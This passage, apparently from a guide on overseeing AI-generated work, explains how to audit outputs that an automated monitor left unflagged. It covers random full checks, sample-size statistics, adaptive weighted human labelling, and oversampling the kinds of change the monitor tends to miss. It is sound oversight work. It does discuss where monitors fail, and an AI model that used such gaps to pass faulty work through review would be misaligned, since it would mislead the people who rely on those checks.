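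Each output in this sample needs a full check. A reviewer who stops after 15 minutes may not realise that anything is left to check, and a second quick look could miss the same faults. The two-line payment change, for example, took a minute to read and passed its tests.

In the 100-output batch, the team could choose ten of the 80 unflagged outputs at random and check them without the 15-minute limit. On average, fewer than one of the ten would be hard, so this would take about 80 extra minutes. Because the sample includes one in eight of the unflagged outputs, each fault found represents about eight among the 80.

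Ten checks are too few for a reliable estimate. If the team finds no faults, it can be 95% sure only that fewer than 20 of the 80 outputs are faulty. If it checks ten outputs in each of ten similar batches and still finds no faults, the upper limit falls to about 3%, or two or three outputs per 80.

Items don't all need the same chance of being selected. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), people are more likely to label an item when the AI's judgements leave more doubt about what a person would say. Every item has some chance of selection, and a selected item that had a one-in-20 chance counts 20 times. This keeps the estimate sound even if the AI judges are biased. The team can stop labelling as soon as the estimate is precise enough. On a set of human votes comparing chatbots, the method needed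 about 870 human labels to reach a chosen precision, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative.

Jarmak advises including the kinds of cases where the automated monitor is most likely to fail, then weighting the results to match the usual mix of work. At the billing company, that could mean choosing more of the small changes to payment code.

Random full checks also keep the time records accurate. If a predictor marks small payment changes as quick and reviewers always stop after 15 minutes, no recorded check of these changes will exceed 15 minutes, even if a full check would have taken longer. The next predictor will learn from those records.
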